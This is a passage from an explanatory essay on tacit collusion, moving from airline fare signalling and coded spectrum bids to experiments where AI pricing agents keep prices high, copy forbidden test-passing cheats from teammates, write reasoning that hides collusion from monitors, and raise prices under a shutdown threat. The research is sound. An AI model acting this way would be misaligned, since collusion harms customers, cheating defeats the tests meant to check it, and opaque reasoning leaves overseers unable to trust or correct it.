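Before American signed, its lawyers asked the government which other practices would remain legal, and the government confirmed its answers in writing. In one of the lawyers' examples, Airline A raises fares by 10 percent on a Friday, with the new fares on sale immediately. Airline B raises its fares by 5 percent on Saturday. Both then withdraw their increases. The next Friday, A raises its fares by 5 percent, B matches the increase on Saturday, and the new fares stay. Over eight days, the airlines have made a proposal, a counter-proposal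 and an agreement using only prices.

The government accepted this because the fares were really on sale, so an airline that raised them risked losing customers for at least 24 hours. It also accepted retaliation in a rival's important markets for the same reason, as long as customers could buy the cheap tickets. The settlement therefore removed only the proposals that an airline could make without risking money. That should discourage some attempts to raise fares, but rivals may also find an airline easier to believe when it puts its own sales at risk.

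*Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller, 2010) compares parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement. Airlines that compete in many of the same markets have more places to punish each other, and the effect of this overlap also weakened and then recovered. Miller concludes that the case had at best a temporary effect on collusion.

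The timing suggests that the airlines were responding to the investigation more than to the limits on what they could file. If the limits had been the main reason fares fell, fares should have stayed down once the limits became binding. Miller's comparison helps rule out causes that affected the whole industry, such as a change in fuel costs, as long as those causes affected both parts of the market equally. But it can't show what would have happened if the government had ended its investigation and left the database alone. The later rise in fares also doesn't prove that airlines had switched to the weekend exchanges that American's lawyers described.

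At least one airline allegedly found a new use for travel dates, which the settlement still let airlines publish. A customer buying a winter fare in summer needs to know when the fare is valid. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), American published stricter advance-purchase rules that applied only to travel on or after a future date. Customers had little use for that date, but it let American propose the stricter rules with much less risk of losing passengers to airlines that had not adopted them.

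American agreed to pay $3 million to settle the claim, days before the ten-year decree was due to expire. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004), which included no admission by American, barred it from using travel dates to start or match a fare increase or to start retaliation in a rival's markets. The government had warned about travel dates in 1994, but a regulator could not remove the field without making the database less useful to customers.

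### Messages in the last three digits of a bid

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave bidders much more freedom when it began auctioning radio licences in 1994. It sold many licences at once, in rounds that continued until nobody raised a bid on any of them. Bidders could enter any dollar amount above a minimum, and everyone could see who had bid what.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied a 1996–97 sale of three licences in each of 493 numbered markets. Two telephone companies, USWest and McLeod, were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, that McLeod had been winning at $287,000. USWest used the last three digits, Rochester's market number, to tell McLeod that it was being punished for bidding there.

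McLeod bid $345,000 to retake Waterloo but kept bidding on Rochester. USWest then bid $62,378 for a third licence that McLeod was winning, in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod raised its bid there to $69,000 to win it back, and left Rochester to USWest. Writing the market number into a bid could cost USWest at most $999, while McLeod had to raise its own bids by $71,000 on these two licences alone.

Bidders could also retaliate without a code, because the choice of licence and the timing of a bid could make the threat clear. When NextWave outbid NorthCoast for a licence in Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid on one in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, that NextWave had held for more than 100 rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back at a higher price and let NorthCoast have Canton.

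Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids for episodes of this kind and found 37:

| | Episodes | Sender soon won the licence it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| With a market number in the bid | 23 | 12 |
| Without one | 14 | 7 |

The success rates are almost identical, so there is no sign that the code made threats more effective. It may still have helped, because Cramton and Schwartz had to exclude some uncoded bids whose purpose was unclear, and a market number would have been most useful in those cases. They also looked for uncoded retaliation only after round 40.

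The effect on revenue is also uncertain. Cramton and Schwartz estimate a direct loss of $12 million to $18 million on the licences that bidders won after successful signalling, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. That estimate would miss any licences that AT&T won cheaply without signalling because rivals feared retaliation and stayed out of its favoured markets.

Cramton and Schwartz therefore also compared the six bidders, out of 153, that used these signals regularly with the rest. The six won licences covering about 40 percent of the available spectrum, measured by population. On the two sets of licences open to all bidders, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while the others paid $4.34. Part of this gap came from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid unusually high prices. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, the figures were $3.06 and $4.41. The gap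 is still large, but the six may have been better at finding bargains for reasons other than signalling.

### Replacing typed bids with a menu

The FCC later replaced typed bids with "click-box" bidding, a menu of preset amounts, so bidders could no longer choose the last three digits of a bid. In two of the auctions that followed, the menu for each licence had nine options. The lowest was the minimum bid, and the others were about 10 percent higher, 20 percent higher and so on.

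In principle, bidders could have built a new code. By bidding on three licences in one round, a bidder could choose three times from a menu of nine, which gives 729 combinations, enough to identify any of the 493 markets. But the new code would have been much more expensive. If the minimum bid is $300,000, each step up the menu adds about $30,000 that the sender must pay if nobody outbids it. The change therefore made coded messages expensive as well as limiting their wording, whereas a menu of free messages such as "raise" and "hold" only limits the wording.

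*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compared one auction in which bidders typed their bids with three in which they chose bids from a menu. The C block auction sold licences reserved for smaller firms, and Auction 35 resold many of them after winners had failed to pay. The other two sold spectrum for advanced wireless services and spectrum in the 700 MHz band.

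| | C block, 1995–96 | Auction 35, 2000–01 | Advanced wireless, 2006 | 700 MHz, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts a bidder could choose | Any above the minimum | 9 | 9 | Up to 3 |
| Bidders' names during the auction | Public | Public | Public | Hidden |
| Bids above the minimum | 48.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Bids more than 5% above the minimum | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| High bidder raising its own bid | 2.04% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.77% |

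Most of the drop from 48.7 to 1.1 percent was inevitable, because about 44 percent of bids in the C block auction were above the minimum by 5 percent or less, and a menu that goes up in steps of 10 percent allows almost no such bids. The drop from 4.3 to 1.0 percent is more informative, because bidders in Auction 35 could still make large jumps and seldom did. Economists suspect that firms use jumps to intimidate rivals, but firms may also jump for other reasons, so fewer jumps do not necessarily mean less collusion.

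Bajari and Yeo also checked whether bidders who switched between sets of licences seemed to be just looking for the best deal. Such a bidder should switch only to a set whose price has risen by no more than the price of the set it leaves. In the C block auction, many switches failed this test in almost every round before round 93, roughly the first half of the auction. In the 700 MHz auction, nearly all switches passed in most rounds after round 33. The other two auctions fell in between. This pattern is consistent with the rule changes having reduced strategic bidding.

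The FCC changed several rules between these auctions, which complicates comparing them. The C block auction had neither minimum opening bids nor a limit on withdrawing bids, while the later auctions had both. Minimum opening bids made it riskier to bid on a licence merely to mislead a rival. They came to 2.6 percent of final prices in Auction 35 and 10.4 percent in the 700 MHz auction. The 700 MHz auction also hid bidders' names and let bidders bid on some licences as a package. The bidders changed too, from mainly small firms to a mixture that included Verizon and AT&T.

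No similar auction held at the same time kept typed bids, so nobody can separate the effect of the menu from these other factors. Final prices don't isolate it either, because they fell from $4.18 to $0.54 per megahertz per person between Auction 35 and the advanced wireless auction, even though both used menus of nine amounts. Bajari and Yeo acknowledge these limits and allow that there may have been no collusion in any of the four auctions.

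The C block auction is also an awkward "before" case for judging the ban on codes, because competition in it was fierce. The best evidence of code bidding comes from the 1996–97 sale that Cramton and Schwartz studied, where competition was light and prices per person and megahertz were about a quarter as high.

### Threats that passed through the menu

Cramton and Schwartz expected bidders to keep retaliating without codes even when they had to choose from preset bids, and an episode from the advanced wireless auction suggests that they did. From round 55, T-Mobile was winning a licence for Hawaii until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been winning since round 62. That was T-Mobile's only bid on Columbia in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on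 Hawaii again.

T-Mobile needed only two ordinary bids to do this. The menu limited how much it could offer for each licence, but it could still choose when to bid and on which of more than 1,000 licences. It also knew which company had outbid it, which made retaliation possible.

The FCC hid those names in the 700 MHz auction. Bajari and Yeo counted apparent retaliation there and in the advanced wireless auction, under definitions of varying strictness:

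| | Advanced wireless (names public) | 700 MHz (names hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest definition | 317 | 275 |
| Strictest definition | 38 | 17 |
| Strictest definition, per 10,000 bids | 23 | 5 |

Many of the episodes in the second column are probably coincidences, since bidders there usually couldn't know whom to punish. The loose definition produces nearly as many cases with names hidden as with names public, so it probably includes a good deal of ordinary bidding. The difference is clearer under the strict definition. Both auctions used menus, so replacing typed bids can't explain this difference. The hidden names are a more likely cause, although the 700 MHz menu was also shorter.

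Bajari and Yeo did not count retaliation in the two earlier auctions, so they have no comparable figure from before bidders had to choose from preset amounts. Their evidence suggests that preset amounts kept bidders from spelling out threats cheaply, but not from making them. For AI agents that bid in auctions, hiding who made each bid may therefore matter more than shortening the list of allowed bids.

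### Announcements that bind the sender

The European Commission tried to make price announcements in container shipping more reliable. Shipping lines had been announcing price increases on their websites and in the press, usually three to five weeks in advance. They gave the route, date and size of each increase but not the full price, and could postpone or change the increase later. The Commission was concerned that the lines were using these announcements to test one another's intentions. In July 2016 it made commitments from 14 lines legally binding, without finding that anyone had broken the law.

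For three years from December 2016, these shipping lines could not publicly announce a price increase without stating the new price. Any announcement had to include the price's main components and come no more than 31 days before the price took effect. While the announced price was valid, a line could charge less but not more.

This rule changed both the wording of announcements and the cost of making them, but the cost fell mainly on lines that announced a low price. Suppose one line announces $1,000 per container and its rivals then announce $1,200. Under the old practice, the first line could have revised its increase upwards, but now it can't charge more than $1,000 until the price expires. A line that announces $1,200 when its rivals announce $1,000 can still lower its price, and loses only the customers who book elsewhere in the meantime.

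A maximum price also doesn't reassure rivals that a line will keep its price up, because the line can undercut its own announcement as freely as the sellers who announced prices in the laboratory could. And a full price gives rivals a more exact target than an increase does. The commitments may have helped customers more than they hindered coordination, since customers could now rely on not paying more than the announced price.

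Comparing freight rates before and after December 2016 would not show whether the commitments affected them. Hanjin, one of the 14 lines, had collapsed a few months earlier, and several of the others merged while the commitments were in force. Most of the large lines serving Europe became bound on the same day, so no similar group of sellers on those routes carried on as before. Routes elsewhere might serve as a comparison, but many of the same companies operated there and could have changed their habits everywhere at once.

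## What AI sellers do when they cannot send messages

The strictest vocabulary a designer could give A and B contains no messages. If AI agents charge high prices even when they cannot send messages, no choice of vocabulary will bring those prices down. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether two agents would do this in the simulated market introduced earlier, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

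The agents ran on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, the two agents set their prices at the same time, then each saw both prices and its own sales and profit. They could look back over the last 100 periods. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so each agent wrote down its plans and what it had learned, and received these notes in the next period. Fish and colleagues didn't tell the agents how demand worked or that their competitor was a program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

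Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The "profit prompt" repeated the instruction to do nothing that would undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices over the last 50 periods were typically well above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to combined profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the profit prompt also confirmed that lower prices sell more, so the two prompts differed more in emphasis than in information.

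The results also held when Fish and colleagues made demand random or uneven, paired different pricing programs, and replaced GPT-4 with the much stronger GPT-5.2.

### Fear of a price war

An agent that cannot receive threats may still expect retaliation. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars in the agents' plans, 221 of them about avoiding one. Because these were a tiny share of the 88,419 sentences the agents wrote, the researchers tested whether they affected prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose a price again.

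The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers had also deleted the agent's other notes, which might have changed its price by itself. But when they did the same with sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the sentence evidently mattered.

The agents' actual retaliation was mild. With the profit prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 1 cent on average after its rival cut by 10 cents. The fitted equation implies that if the rival's price stayed down, the agent would eventually lower its own by about 2 cents in total. Suppose both sellers charge 1.90 and one cuts to 1.80. If the other only drops to 1.88, the demand formula gives the undercutter about 9 percent more profit than before, for as long as these prices last.

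Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but punishment this weak wouldn't deter price cuts. The average could hide a harsher response to deep cuts, though other experiments have also found that AI agents often do nothing to enforce high prices. The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rival would never have started.

### Four sellers, four models

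In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, groups of four people who could not communicate priced close to cost, but some AI agents keep prices much higher. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a larger version of the same market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

Lee used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The agents could not communicate. Lee ran every market with four sellers of one kind, every market with two sellers of each of two kinds, and one market with all four models. Each had 20 runs of 200 periods. These are averages for the last 50 periods:

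| Sellers | Average price | Price index | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 16 |
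| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5 |

The best laboratory evidence for fixed vocabularies came from groups of four people, who could not raise prices much without talking. Four Claude sellers captured most of the extra profit available to a cartel without exchanging messages, so that evidence may not apply to AI agents.

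In 14 of their 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, above what a cartel would have charged. The sellers lost most of their customers at these prices and earned less than they would have by competing, so their negative profit index isn't a sign of competition. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices.

Sharing a model led some sellers to start at the same price. In the first period of every run, every Gemini seller charged 3.00 and every Claude seller charged 2.50. Prices in most of these markets then fell to near the monopoly price and stayed there. But four of the 20 all-Gemini runs ended up stuck at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half its competitive profit.

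Mixing the models didn't reliably lower prices. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The market with one seller of each kind was much more competitive. This is the best-supported effect of mixing, but it is only borderline significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The apparent effects of particular pairs, such as Gemini raising DeepSeek's prices, are less certain.

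When sellers in the same market ran on different models, those that kept prices high didn't earn the most. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. By charging less, DeepSeek achieved a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini, and GPT.

DeepSeek could keep its advantage because its rivals seldom retaliated. When a rival undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. A larger cut would also have raised a seller's profit until the others responded. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price and one drops to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. But Gemini sellers changed their prices in only 8 percent of the later periods, and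 Claude sellers in only 3 percent. Their prices seem to have stayed high mainly because the sellers had stopped trying new prices.

The agents' notes may not reveal silent coordination. Forms of the word "collusion" appeared in 21 to 34 percent of the Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek notes but in only 0.1 percent of the GPT notes, even though all-GPT markets had the highest prices. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found a similar problem when they compared nine models' written reasoning with what drove their prices in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model wrote openly about aiming to cooperate, but the model that described its pricing most accurately also charged more than the competitive level. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning is not enough by itself.

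### Changing what the sellers know and want

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, looked for differences between sellers that would bring silent prices down. Their main experiments used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in a version with 32 billion parameters. Patient sellers had instructions to maximise long-run profit with a discount factor of 0.95, while short-sighted ones had a discount factor of 0. These are averages from ten runs of each pairing in the two-seller market:

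| Pairing | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers, same model and data | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One uses a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | 1.47 | about 0% |

Hiding one seller's prices from the other removed more than two-thirds of the price increase. In one run, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices held its own at 1.60, and the rival learned to undercut it at 1.55. This effect is larger than that of many message limits, but hiding prices would be hard in a market like A and B's, where they are public.

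A difference in model size only caused delay. Prices took 458 periods to come together instead of 195, then ended up almost as high.

Keppo and colleagues also paired the language model with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns prices by trial and error. Prices never settled within 1,000 periods. They were 2 percent above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning, but 8 percent above if it was still learning, slightly more than when one seller couldn't see the other's prices. The researchers' conclusion that the mismatch disrupts collusion entirely therefore seems too strong.

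They report that adding sellers made collusion harder too, with prices 36 percent above the competitive level for three sellers, 11 percent for four and 3 percent for five. But they compare all these prices with the competitive price for two sellers, and that benchmark should fall as more sellers join. Recalculating the benchmarks from the market's demand formula gives a different picture:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index |
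|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price, perhaps partly because it was a round number. Five sellers still priced about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, although their prices had not settled by the end.

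### Telling agents not to collude

Keppo and colleagues then tried an instruction to avoid collusion, which didn't explain how. They used GPT-5-mini, with five runs of each pairing:

| Pairing | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 2.31 (+57%) | 1.04 (−29%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 2.00 (+36%) | 1.05 (−28%) |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | 2.09 (+42%) | 1.44 (−2%) |
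| Two short-sighted sellers | 1.05 (−29%) | 1.03 (−30%) |

(The percentages compare each price with the competitive price of 1.47.)

Two patient sellers charged far more than the monopoly price. If both charge 2.31, their profit index is only about 0.14, compared with about 0.96 if both charge 2.00. Making one seller short-sighted therefore helped customers, but it also brought the sellers' profits close to those of a perfect cartel.

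The instruction had a very large effect, but it made most pairs sell barely above their cost of 1. At a shared price of 1.04, each seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit. Companies would have good reason to leave out such an instruction, and Keppo and colleagues point out that regulators might be unable to check for it.

It may not work on other models or in other markets either. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which agents chose quantities instead of prices. A ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but external enforcement did. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tried logging agents' decisions, asking for one revision, and vetoing prices. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level and revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed too high under all three.

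### Two sellers taking advice from one model

Fish and colleagues made sure that the model's developer did not train on their agents' queries, so the agents could not influence each other through later training. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) presents a theoretical model of what could happen without that precaution. Two sellers ask the same AI model for prices and follow its advice, and the provider retrains the AI model on both sellers' results.

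Each seller can price high or low. With one of the settings that Cao and Hu use, the profits are as follows, with A's first:

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A prices low** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

A always earns more by pricing low, whatever B does. But A and B don't choose independently. In each round, the AI model leans towards either high or low prices, and the lean is the same for both sellers. Each seller's advice then matches the lean with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. Both sellers therefore get the same advice with probability

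$$m = \rho^2 + (1-\rho)^2.$$

Suppose the model is equally likely to lean toward high or low prices. A seller advised to price high earns 3m + 1.5(1 − m) on average, and a seller advised to price low earns 2m + 3.5(1 − m). The seller advised to price high earns more when m is above 2/3, which requires ρ above about 0.789. At ρ = 0.85, the averages are 2.62 for high-price advice and 2.38 for low-price advice. At ρ = 0.7, they are 2.37 for high and 2.63 for low.

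If high-price advice has done better, retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often. That advice did better only because B usually received it too, and A could still have earned more in every round by pricing low. Neither seller needs to send a message, plan a punishment or know that the other uses the same model.

The process stops short of constant high prices. Once nearly all the advice is to price high, a seller advised to price low almost always faces a high-priced rival and earns 3.5, so low-price advice starts to look better. At ρ = 0.85, a model that initially leans high more than 15.4 percent of the time ends up leaning high 84.6 percent of the time, and about 74 percent of its advice is to price high. A model that starts below 15.4 percent ends up always leaning low.

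Those figures assume that the provider collects a lot of data before each retraining. With less data, chance can push the model to the competitive outcome. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations with a model that started equally likely to favour high or competitive prices. It ended up favouring high prices in 15 percent of them when the provider retrained after every round, 70 percent with four rounds between retrainings, 95 percent with 16, and all of them with 64.

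The mechanism depends on strong assumptions. Both sellers must share their prices and profits with the provider, which must retrain the model to favour whichever advice has earned more. The mechanism also assumes that there are only two sellers and that neither gives the model its price history. If sellers sometimes ignore the advice, the effect is the same as lowering ρ.

Lee's experiment, which involved no retraining, supports one part of the theory. Gemini and Claude sellers started with identical prices, but GPT sellers' opening prices varied widely, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee matching advice. In *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, revised in June 2026, Cao and Hu add that using different providers pushes the market towards competition. Lee's results from mixed markets only partly support this.

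Cao and Hu also dropped the word "collusion" from the new title. The new title fits the mechanism better, because nobody punishes a seller for cutting its price. A designer could lower ρ by making the advice more random, but sellers usually want consistent prices. Restricting what A and B can say to each other would have no effect.

### Copying a cheat from shared work

Bad behaviour can also spread without messages outside pricing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents solved programming problems. They could pass one faulty test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could see code that their teammates had submitted earlier. When this record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who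 saw only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked as accepted, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Cheating spread mostly through the code itself, but in some experiments agents could also post messages in a team chat. A cheater's message recommending the cheat made no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it), but an honest agent's warning about the faulty test cut the number to 18. This copying isn't collusion as defined here, because no agent punished another for staying honest. But a fixed vocabulary would still let agents see the shared code, and unless the menu included such a warning, it would block the one kind of message that reduced cheating.

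## What an open text channel adds among AI agents

Limiting AI sellers to a fixed menu of messages can lower prices only by as much as free text raised them. Many sellers that could not communicate already priced well above the competitive level, so the relevant comparison is between the prices AI agents set when they can write to each other and the prices they set when they cannot.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers that could message each other with sellers that could not. Five sellers and five buyers, all AI agents running on GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each round, each agent could name one price and trade at most one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their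 prices. In ten sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to the other sellers, who read it before the next round. In another ten, sellers could not send messages. The instructions did not suggest using messages to fix prices.

### Higher asking prices and fewer sales

Sellers with messages kept asking for more than $90, and their asking prices moved closer together over time. Sellers without messages did so only in the first ten rounds. But the prices at which lots actually sold differed by less than $3:

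| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from a CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

(The last column divides total profit by the average profit per lot. The agents could have traded 150 lots.)

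The difference between the first two prices could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the reported intervals gives p ≈ 0.06. Changing the sellers' model had an equally large effect. In a separate comparison where all sellers could send messages, GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers $88.63.

Sellers who could message each other seem to have earned less because they held out for prices that buyers refused. On the same rough figures, buyers also did worse, gaining about $410 in total when sellers could message each other and $980 when they couldn't. Most of the harm therefore came from trades that never happened. But the profit figures vary a lot between sessions, so even this difference is uncertain.

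Agrawal and colleagues also had another model rate the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination, and the ratings were clearly higher when the sellers could message each other. But those sellers had each other's proposals to think about, which could raise the ratings even if the proposals didn't affect prices.

The competitive price in this market is also unclear. Agrawal and colleagues use $90, halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. But with five buyers for five sellers, every seller can find a buyer at any price between $80 and $100, so none needs to undercut the others. Cahyono (2026) faced this problem in *Sticky Collusion*, which repeated the auction with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. In each of five sessions, all the sellers asked the same price. When Cahyono erased the sellers' memories and past messages, they read the public record of trades and kept asking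 that price. It stayed at about $97 in one session and between about $87 and $90.50 in the others.

Pressure from management had a clearer effect than the channel. In some sessions, the CEO told each seller in a message that management was scoring the average price of its trades and would decommission it if its margins were poor. The average price rose to $96.26, well beyond what chance would explain. A seller facing that threat has reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others do, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may not have been colluding. The researchers did not put the same pressure on sellers without the channel, so the channel may have contributed nothing to the increase.

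In the oversight sessions, another model read the messages, and sellers knew they could lose their trading licences for colluding. If the overseer found serious collusion, it cut all later messages to five characters. The average price fell to $86.24, close to the price without a channel. But oversight made almost no difference when the CEO's message was also present.

### Price-fixing in plain words

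In another set of simulated auctions, using models available in 2025, three sellers and three buyers traded for eight rounds and could message one another. Their instructions were to maximise profit and did not mention coordination. Sellers still proposed minimum prices, urged each other not to undercut, and took turns making the cheapest offer. A separate model rated the transcripts for illegality on a scale up to 10. Its ratings reached 7 or more in 75 percent of games for Grok 4 and 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta. Eleven other models fell between these two.

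When sellers could not message each other, some made deals with buyers. In one case, the seller asked 40, the buyer bid 64, and they traded at the midpoint of 52. The low ask and high bid helped them get matched ahead of their rivals while still trading at the price they wanted. A designer who restricts messages between sellers may therefore need to watch other channels too. The results include no auctions without messages, so they show what agents were willing to write but not how much the messages raised prices.

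Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion among groups of agents running on its Claude models. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a summary for the Chinese site Huxiu, says that agents built on the same model could collude on prices through public signals without communicating directly. This account is secondhand, but it fits the high prices that sellers reached without exchanging messages in other experiments.

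The same research suggests what useful work a menu might prevent. 冷眸 describes 45 agents that shared a forum while searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter as much text. About half of the forum group's finds were outside the core directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, the two groups used about the same amount of text per flaw but found mostly different flaws. The forum group could decide where to look and divide up the work, which would be harder with a few preset signals.

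### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu test whether either agent enforces a high price by copying a running market, including both agents' histories and notes. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price by 10 percent for one period, then let the original and the copy continue. Both use the same random draws, so apart from some noise in how the models run, any difference in the other agent's later prices comes from the cut.

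Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the audit forces one down to 1.63 in the copy. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut and its response is scored as 1. Ignoring the cut is scored as 0. Even a seller with no intention to punish, one that cares only about current profit, would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut in this market. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response and check whether cheating was profitable.

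The first test of the audit used agents known to punish price cuts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was instructed to hold the monopoly price and to answer a price cut with a period at the competitive price. It lowered its price by 1.72 times the size of the cut, and the agent that made the cut lost money.

Among nine prompted pricing agents without such instructions, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts by matching them, and this seemed to depend on whether it was weighing future profit. In one market, Tran and Yu left the model's price history and notes unchanged, including its written plan to match cuts, but told it that only current profit counted. Its response to price cuts fell from 0.99 to 0.40, about the same as that of a seller with no interest in punishment. Even with the original instructions, GPT-5.2 settled at cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

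Some of the other models' high prices may have had little to do with strategy. Tran and Yu multiplied all the market's money values by ten, which should leave the price index unchanged if agents are playing any equilibrium, collusive or competitive, but the index changed in six of seven tests. Phi-4's index fell from 0.85 to −0.09, so the model was probably choosing prices partly because of how the numbers looked.

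The audit can also distinguish between agents that charge identical prices. Tran and Yu trained one small model against a rival that always copied its last price, and another against the cheating rival described earlier. They then paired each model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, a seller could cut its price by 10 percent and gain 39 percent of a period's competitive profit, because the other seller didn't respond. In the second, the other seller matched the cut, and the seller that cut its price lost 18 percent. Only the second pair was enforcing its high price, and only four of nine training runs against the cheating rival produced such a pair. Even then, cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable.

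### Traders who talked about cooperation

Tran and Yu added messages to a different market, where two traders privately know what an asset is worth. In each period, both place orders, other traders add random orders, and the price moves with the total. Larger orders push the price towards the asset's true value, leaving less profit on each unit. A cartel therefore trades less than competitors. For each unit by which the asset's value differs from its average, competing traders would each order 0.71 units, while cartel members would each order 0.53 and earn an eighth more.

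Before adding messages, Tran and Yu forced traders to deviate in many versions of this market. No model punished a rival unless told to. Two of the 140 tests, which include those with messages, showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. This evidence is strongest where traders could see each other's orders. When they saw only the total, even traders told to punish barely reacted, because they could not easily tell whether anyone had deviated.

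In the version with messages, each trader could write up to 30 words per period, and the other trader read them in the next period. The traders were two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, and neither used extended reasoning. Each version ran for 40 sessions of 200 periods. Another model then classified 300 randomly chosen messages from each of the three main versions.

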